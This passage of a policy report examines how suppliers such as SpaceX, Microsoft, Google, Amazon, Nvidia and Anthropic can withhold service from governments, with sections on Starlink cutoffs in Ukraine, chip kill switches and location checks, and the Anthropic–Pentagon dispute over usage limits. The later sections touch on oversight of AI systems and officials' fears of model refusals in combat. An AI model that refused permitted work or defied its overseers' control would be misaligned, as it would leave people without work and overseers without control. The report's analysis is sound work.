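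Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted. Its sources thought Musk feared a Russian nuclear response, a fear some senior American officials shared, but none of the sources described an order from Washington. On this evidence, Musk made the decision himself. Ukraine had no substitute that week, and its officers could not plan around the loss because nobody had told them whether the outage was a fault, sabotage or a refusal.

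### The Pentagon becomes the customer

SpaceX told the Pentagon in autumn 2022 that it could not keep paying for much of Ukraine's Starlink service. Musk soon said SpaceX would continue anyway, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for the service. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work.

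Ukraine later gained access to Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces that uses the same satellites. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that Starshield was created partly because of worries in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink (*Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026). A paying government would have a contract to enforce, and Musk would no longer be deciding alone. But Ukraine would still depend on another country's decisions, and SpaceX's engineers would still operate the network.

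### Shutting out Russian users, February 2026

Russian troops also used Starlink, although American sanctions barred its sale to them. They bought terminals through intermediaries and by late 2025 were fitting them to attack drones, which made the drones much harder to jam. On 27 January 2026 one such drone reportedly struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

Within days SpaceX and Ukraine had set a speed limit for terminals. Any terminal that exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes would reboot (TechRadar, *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit*, 2026). SpaceX and Ukraine then introduced a whitelist. Ukraine lists the permitted terminals, and SpaceX blocks all the others (Khimich, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026). SpaceX therefore acted at the request of the government whose territory it was serving, against people who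 had no right to the service.

The terminals stopped working along the front on the night of 4 February. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called this a catastrophe for the enemy, and Russian military bloggers complained of chaos. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

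Ukrainian commanders were more cautious about the effect. One told the Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, and the chief of staff of the Azov Corps had noticed no change yet (*Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*). A drone operator expected the advantage to last a few weeks. The territory Ukraine regained suggests that the cutoff helped, but nobody has separated its effect from the other factors in the offensive.

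Russia could fall back on fibre-optic cable, radio links and a few satellites in high orbits, all slower or less convenient than Starlink. *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Russia also tried to regain access to Starlink by advertising for Ukrainians who would register terminals in their own names. Khimich writes that one Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. In Khimich's view, a service that any civilian can buy will always be open to military abuse.

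The whitelist also cut off some of the Ukrainian troops it was meant to help. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer who lost communications at two combat positions, though her unit soon brought in another system.

### The speed cap on Ukraine, October to December 2026

Ukraine's military used special accounts that exempted it from the speed limit. Overnight on 13 October 2026, terminals with these accounts began losing their connection on fast-moving drones. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) recorded failures at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. The limit then settled at about 160 km/h, was lifted on 24 October and returned in November. By the end of that month, it applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

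Ukraine had helped to set up the controls that now slowed its own drones. SpaceX already had a speed limit, a list of terminals and a way to exempt accounts, so slowing the Ukrainian military only required changing which accounts were exempt.

The people who might have ordered the cap have given incompatible accounts:

| Speaker | Who limited Starshield |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military decides, and ultimately the president |
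| President Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Nobody at the White House |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon issued no directive |
| SpaceX | Nobody; it had changed nothing |

Press investigations also conflict over who ordered the slowdown. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that the Pentagon's leaders received a message that the service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, carried in Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, found that Musk gave the order. Some officials said he had acted alone, while another source said he had first spoken to senior members of the administration, including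 Trump.

These two accounts can both be true if someone at the White House asked for the slowdown and Musk agreed to it. Musk and Trump were both angry about Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries, and Trump blamed the strikes for high diesel prices. The Journal also reported that SpaceX representatives called the White House afterwards to agree to say that the two sides had coordinated in advance. They would hardly have needed to do this if SpaceX had received a clear order.

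SpaceX told Ukraine that the problem was technical. A fault might explain the erratic service in the first days, but not why a cap later followed the boundary of Russian-occupied territory. Zelensky objected that restricting service there partly recognised the land as Russia's. By contrast, Musk admitted that SpaceX had restricted Ukraine's use of commercial Starlink, and accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service with offensive drone strikes. Ukraine denied the accusation.

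It is unclear whether the contract for Ukraine's Starshield service is in effect. Militarnyi cites a report that Germany pays for the service under a contract that runs to April 2027. But on 2 December Rubio said that the Starshield contracts were not yet final or in effect, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *Рубіо*. A NATO official had said the day before that the alliance still could not tell who was making the decisions.

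The speed cap mostly affected drones that strike targets 50 to 200 kilometres away, which fly at roughly twice the permitted speed, and drones that chase Russia's newer jet-powered attack drones. Soldiers with stationary terminals barely noticed it. Stefan Korshak of the Kyiv Post, cited by TechRadar, reported that the strike drones had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road by 60 percent before the cap halted their campaign. UNIAN's *Сбои в работе Starshield лишают ВСУ ключевого преимущества для наступления* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, credits the strikes with a key part in stopping Russia's advance in 2026.

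The damage to air defence is harder to measure. Ukraine said it was intercepting about 80 percent of drones in early October, but there is no comparable figure for the weeks under the cap.

Ukraine has found partial workarounds. Interceptor operators went back to older radio links. In November Ukrainian forces used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, to attack a bridge between Russia and Crimea, but the service needs specialist operators. One manufacturer unveiled a strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap. The European Union does not expect its own satellite network, IRIS², until 2029, and its foreign policy chief concedes that Europe cannot replace Starlink in the short term. The switching time, T, is therefore a few weeks for a clumsy workaround and about three years for a comparable service.

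The US government would struggle to punish SpaceX for the cap. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has threatened to withhold money for SpaceX's systems, writing that Congress cannot fund government systems "that the government will not fully control" (Mollman, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, 2026). But the armed forces rely on the company's rockets and satellites. In 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to consider whether it counted as notice to end the contract. The Pentagon's inspector general has declined to investigate the slowdown, calling it a contractual matter (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*,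 2026).

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said it had used the calls to research air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for detaining people in the West Bank. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what the unit planned to store.

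Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said a review found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired a law firm to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

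Microsoft said it had not read the ministry's files and had relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it was buying. A cloud owner can therefore learn something about a customer's conduct without looking at its data, but a developer whose model runs on a classified network cannot. Still, Microsoft did not notice the surveillance until journalists reported it.

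The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to supply cybersecurity services. It made the decision without an order from the US government, a close ally of Israel.

Unit 8200 had had seven weeks' warning. The Guardian reported that it moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. The minimum time for such a move is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection:

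8,000 terabytes ÷ 100 gigabits per second ≈ 7.4 days

A connection a tenth as fast would take more than ten weeks to move the data, and moving the software built around it usually takes longer. An Israeli official said that the cutoff had not damaged the military's abilities. He had an incentive to say so, but the claim is plausible because storage is easy to replace if another large cloud company will accept the customer. Microsoft stopped supporting a use it objected to, but the use probably continued.

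### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Microsoft's dispute with the International Criminal Court began in February 2025, when Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk fines and prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

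Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. This is compatible with Khan losing his account, but leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him, and how much choice either thought it had. When Washington sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, their email kept working, which Microsoft attributed to a change in its policy. A company under a sanctions order may thus have some room to interpret it.

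Khan could replace an email account in a day, but the court needed much longer to replace the software on about 1,800 workstations. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would move from Microsoft to openDesk, a set of office programs from a company that the German government owns. The programs are open source, so the court can run them on machines it chooses and keep using them if the supplier withdraws.

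The court's choice fits the threat it faced, because Google's office software might have matched Microsoft's more closely, but Google has to obey the same sanctions. Microsoft had promised European customers that April that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A legal challenge could delay a suspension, but Microsoft might still lose.

### The Nimbus contract

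Israel sought protection against a cutoff in Project Nimbus, its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. A lawyer for its finance ministry told reporters that year that the terms barred the companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported, based on leaked finance ministry documents, that neither company may suspend or restrict Israel's use of its cloud, even if Israel breaks the company's terms of service. They also reported that a company breaching this term would face financial penalties and a lawsuit.

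The reported Nimbus terms go further than the "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wants from AI developers. They make it a breach of contract for the supplier to withdraw service over misuse that would justify withdrawal under an ordinary usage policy. They also raise P, the retaliation a company expects if it refuses.

According to the documents, if a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must reportedly pay Israel a sum that encodes the telephone prefix of the country that issued the order. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an American order (prefix 1) and 3,900 shekels for an Italian one (prefix 39).

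Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations categorically wrong, and said its acceptable use policy governs Nimbus. Amazon denied having any process for circumventing its duties of confidentiality. The finance ministry also denied making companies break the law, but said Google and Amazon are bound by strict contractual obligations. Google's statement about its policy is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on restrictions. The Intercept had reported in 2024 that contract documents referred to terms of service adjusted for Israel, not Google's usual ones.

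Such a clause cannot physically stop a company from closing an account, and an American company could not safely honor it in defiance of a US government order. It is more useful against pressure from employees or shareholders, because managers can reply that cutting off the customer would breach a contract. If Unit 8200 did take its recordings to Amazon and the Nimbus terms cover them, it moved from a supplier that could enforce a usage policy to one that had promised not to.

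## What chip and data-centre suppliers can withhold, 2022 to 2026

Unit 8200 could leave Microsoft within days because other cloud companies sell similar storage. Companies that make AI chips or chipmaking machines have far fewer competitors. But a chip keeps working after the buyer installs it, so its maker can withhold only what it has not yet supplied.

### From ASML to the data centre

The chip supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Nikon and Canon make older types of these machines, but only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of one. It had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

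TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. It made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives. New capacity takes years to build, even for the most experienced manufacturer. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later, in late 2024.

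The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A customer that leaves Nvidia has to adapt its software and then wait for the new chips.

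Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are at the end of the supply chain. They own AI data centres and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. Few governments could build anything similar quickly, but many could rent. The leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so much of it serves other customers and purposes. The Pentagon has had cloud contracts with all four companies since December 2022.

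| Link | Leading supplier | Alternatives for advanced work | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | None | Five years or more |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Samsung, Intel | Two to four years |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Google, Amazon, AMD | Several months to two years |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Each other, Oracle, smaller firms | Weeks or months to rent, years to build |

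These times are rough estimates and apply only if other suppliers are willing and legally able to sell. Secret work takes longer to move because the new site needs security approval.

ASML is the hardest of these companies to replace, but it could hardly use that position against a single government. It sells to chip manufacturers, so cutting off TSMC would harm every government and company that needs TSMC's chips. A cloud company, by contrast, can close one ministry's account without affecting other customers. China is the exception for ASML, which sells directly to Chinese manufacturers, so refusing to supply them would mostly harm China.

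### What keeps working after a refusal

A government that owns its chips can keep running them without Nvidia's permission. According to Sharma's newspaper column *'Kill switch'* (2026), there is no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling chips over a breach of export rules.

Nvidia can still refuse to deliver more chips, replace broken ones or update the software they need. Updates fix security flaws and help new models run well, so the government would feel the effects of losing them gradually. Hardware faults also build up. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips for 54 days in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times. At that rate, about 8 percent of the chips would fail in a year if every fault meant a dead chip. The real figure is probably lower, because a restart clears some faults.

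Chipmaking machines depend much more on their maker's engineers, who maintain them on site. This is why servicing became contentious in the Match Act, a bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Earlier wording would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would now only require them to get US permission.

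When chips are scarce, a supplier may not need to refuse an order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes shortages of both AI chips and the memory used with them. A supplier that dislikes a customer can deliver late and blame the shortage, and the customer would struggle to prove otherwise. Peter Feaver described similar foot-dragging by soldiers.

### How quickly a fixed stock falls behind

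A government that gets no new chips loses ground because everyone else keeps buying. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Suppose that a government's own capacity stayed the same throughout that year. Its share of the world total would then be:

New share = old share ÷ 4.6 ≈ 22 percent of the old share

A government that began with 1 percent of the world's capacity would end with about 0.22 percent, although its machines would do as much work as before.

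Capacity to run agents grew faster than computing power, which grew 2.6 times. The table shows what fraction of its former share the government would keep on each measure if growth were steady through the year.

| Months without new chips | Capacity to run agents | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 79% |
| 6 | 47% | 62% |
| 12 | 22% | 38% |

The example assumes that the government starts with a typical mix of chips, that none of them fail, and that better software doesn't get more work out of them. If 8 percent of the chips failed during the year and nobody replaced them, the government would keep 20 percent of its former share instead of 22, so the missing deliveries account for far more of the loss than the missing repairs.

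A government that loses its chip supplier but still gets new models is much better off than one that loses both. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Some of that fall comes from newer chips, but some comes from better models that would also run on old ones.

A falling share also matters more when the work is competitive. A military racing an adversary to find software flaws needs to keep up with what the adversary can run, while an agency that reads the same number of documents every month can carry on with its old chips.

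When a government owns its chips, B in the earlier formula (the value it still gets while it switches suppliers) starts out close to V (the value of the full service). A chip company therefore can't stop an operation planned for next week, but it can affect what the government will be able to do next year. A government that rents its chips doesn't have this protection.

### Location checks and remote shut-off

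A remote off switch would remove this delay. The US and Chinese governments and Nvidia have been in dispute over the idea since 2025. The dispute began because many of the best US AI chips were smuggled into China despite US sales restrictions in place since October 2022. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

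In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, concluded that such checks would probably work best alongside a few physical inspections.

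Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Chinese government summoned Nvidia that summer over the American tracking proposals. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported that China's internet regulator accused the company of having already built kill switches and extensive tracking into its chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement it published in English and Chinese. It also argued that its chips should never have such controls, because hackers would eventually find them. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government built-in access and that researchers found to have fundamental flaws. Nvidia compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

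This is a strong argument against remote shut-off, since an attacker who took over the switch could disable hospitals and government computers together. It is weaker against location checks, which can reveal where a chip is without being able to turn it off. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject both, because Chinese customers would be less likely to buy chips that Washington could track or disable.

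The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the milder measure, the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Companies might be able to comply through audits or signed statements instead of trackers. In its official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need only about ten more staff.

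In June the bill's House sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does not direct the commerce secretary to require a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip working outside a set area. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not affect the US government's data centres there.

Under this wording, officials could not cite the Act as a reason to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still build one, and the amendment leaves the government's other export-control powers intact. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, therefore overstates the wording's effect by calling it an explicit ban on kill switches.

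The chip industry also argued that location checks might not be feasible. In March 2026 its trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could carry out such checks. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

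Nvidia's public position shifted after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November 2026 to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling. American officials suspect that she is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and can verify their location.

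Fleet Intelligence only reads data from the chips, and Nvidia has not said when foreign neoclouds will have to use it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software therefore gives Nvidia what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, the ability to monitor users, but not a chokepoint, the ability to cut them off.

As of 4 December 2026, Eastland reported, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but Congress had not passed it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, which would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. If the government could let those licences lapse, the requirement would work much like a remote off switch, and foreign governments would need continuing American permission to use chips they had already paid for.

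### What governments can withhold from chip companies

Chip companies need government permission to sell abroad. The Trump administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It could have refused any of these exports. A rule issued in November also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

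Further restrictions are likely. The defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as capable, to China for at least 18 months. Under the Match Act, the United States would first negotiate with its allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply its own controls to their companies. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so Washington has considerable power over it.

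Subsidies and permits matter more to companies that build factories and data centres. Congress funded American chip production through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and some governments have since bought stakes in chip makers. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law to speed up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The law also requires new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026).

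Governments have less power as customers. Nvidia (2025) announced seven new systems for two American national laboratories, Argonne and Los Alamos, but cloud companies buy far more chips than governments do. If Nvidia refused to supply its own government, officials could still issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Because chips are physical goods, such an order would raise few of the legal doubts that an order for an AI model would.

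Nvidia has influenced Washington mostly through lobbying. In 2025, with White House support, it persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on its chips. When the Commerce Department drafted conditions for sales to China in early 2026, Nvidia collected comments from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed them to officials. It is not clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

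Nvidia's relationship with the president is unusually close. After Huang resigned on 12 November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president has a strong reason not to refuse him, though this does not amount to government control of the company. The White House has not always taken Nvidia's side, however. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House helped to write parts of the AI Overwatch Act aimed at Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres.

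### Refusals on principle

Cloud companies have occasionally refused governments on principle. Microsoft refused a unit of Israel's defence ministry in 2025, and Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract in 2018 at least partly for this reason.

There is no well-known case of a chip designer or manufacturer refusing to fill a government's order solely because it objected to the intended use. The nearest example came in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Intel condemned the invasion and stopped all shipments to Russia and Belarus that March, and Nvidia and AMD also stopped selling to Russia. But new American export controls already barred much of this trade, so it is hard to tell how far the companies acted on principle. Russia kept obtaining Western chips through intermediaries.

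Nvidia also objects to kill switches partly on principle, but it was refusing to add a feature rather than refusing to supply a customer. The company has generally wanted to sell more chips abroad than Washington would allow.

Chip companies are also badly placed to object to particular uses. Nvidia's products often go through a server manufacturer and a cloud company before a government uses them, and the same chip can run a weather forecast or a surveillance programme. A chip designer lacks even the business records that Microsoft relied on in Israel, and it would need the cloud company's help to stop one programme without disrupting others.

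## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the chip makers, Anthropic told its own government it would not allow two uses of its product, and it kept refusing when officials threatened to punish it. Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from emails and sworn statements that the two sides filed in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but her account of events rests largely on facts that neither side disputed.

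### How Claude reached the classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners such as Palantir. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that ordinary Claude may refuse to work with.

The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government for $1 per agency for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

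Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, later said that the company had become "deeply embedded" there. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Anthropic's rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it began using Claude Gov. The security agency granted the clearance while both limits were in force.

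### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute arose from talks about expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. The talks began in September 2025. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

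Michael had taken over the military's AI portfolio that August and thought the existing terms were too restrictive. He raised scenarios with Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, and each time the company offered an exception. The Republic quoted him as saying he decided exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. According to Fortune (2026), he also complained that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

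No contract can list every future case, so someone has to decide the cases it leaves out. Economists call the right to decide them a residual right of control. An "all lawful uses" clause gives this right to the government, while a usage policy leaves much of it with the supplier, who can decide whether an existing prohibition covers a new use.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. Its main worry about surveillance was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. A government could always legally collect scattered facts about people, but it can now have a model assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its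 user intended.

The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal. Amodei answered that American law permits some domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). If the Pentagon was right, it could have written the ban into the contract without giving up any lawful operation. But the ban would have given a supplier grounds to argue about what counted as mass surveillance, and this seems to have been the Pentagon's real objection.

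On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. This strengthened Michael's bargaining position, because he could no longer make an exception for Anthropic without going against Hegseth's written policy.

Amodei detailed his proposed limits in an email on 15 January. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

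Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. An orderly handover would spare the Pentagon most of the harm of a sudden departure, so the offer would be odd if he were trying to exploit its dependence. The offer fits better with a company that cared about its limits and was willing to lose the contract over them.

### The telephone call

The two sides disagree about what would have happened in an emergency. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a scenario in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. A defence official gave the Washington Post a similar account, but with a nuclear missile and a meeting in January (reprinted in The Philadelphia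 Inquirer, 2026). The official described Amodei's reply as an offer to let the Pentagon call the company.

In a sworn declaration, Michael dated the exchange to a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In public he wrote more sharply that the department wanted to use AI without calling Amodei "for permission to shoot down an enemy drone swarms", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*.

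Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. A spokesperson told NBC News that every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restrictions on operations beyond those in its usage policy.

There is no recording, and both sides may be describing the same conversation. A supplier might consider an offer of quick exceptions generous, while an officer with ten minutes to stop a missile would take it as a demand to ask permission. But by Michael's own account, Anthropic readily granted exceptions for the missile and the drone swarm during the talks, which suggests that the company was willing to settle such cases in advance.

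An officer who skipped the call would have broken a contract, but the model would still have worked, because Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with Claude on a classified network.

### Questions after the Caracas raid

In early January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine inquiry, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a hint that they might lose access to Claude.

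Michael told a podcast that he began to imagine the software failing in the next fight because "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He took this concern to Hegseth, and described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders saw how much they depended on one supplier without an alternative. He then contacted OpenAI. He said he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

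The government later said that one reason to distrust Anthropic was that an executive had asked a software vendor about an operation, apparently in the same conversation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the raid or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

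Richard Emerson's account of power fits this episode well. Anthropic had made no threat, but its question made the Pentagon notice its dependence on the company and start looking for other suppliers.

### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

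Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Although they contradicted each other as descriptions of Anthropic, they worked together as bargaining moves, since the first made refusing more damaging to Anthropic and the second suggested that refusing would achieve nothing.

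The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before Amodei answered. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" and included legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions.

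At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that needed to phase it out, such as the Pentagon, had six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this order to contractors.

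Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

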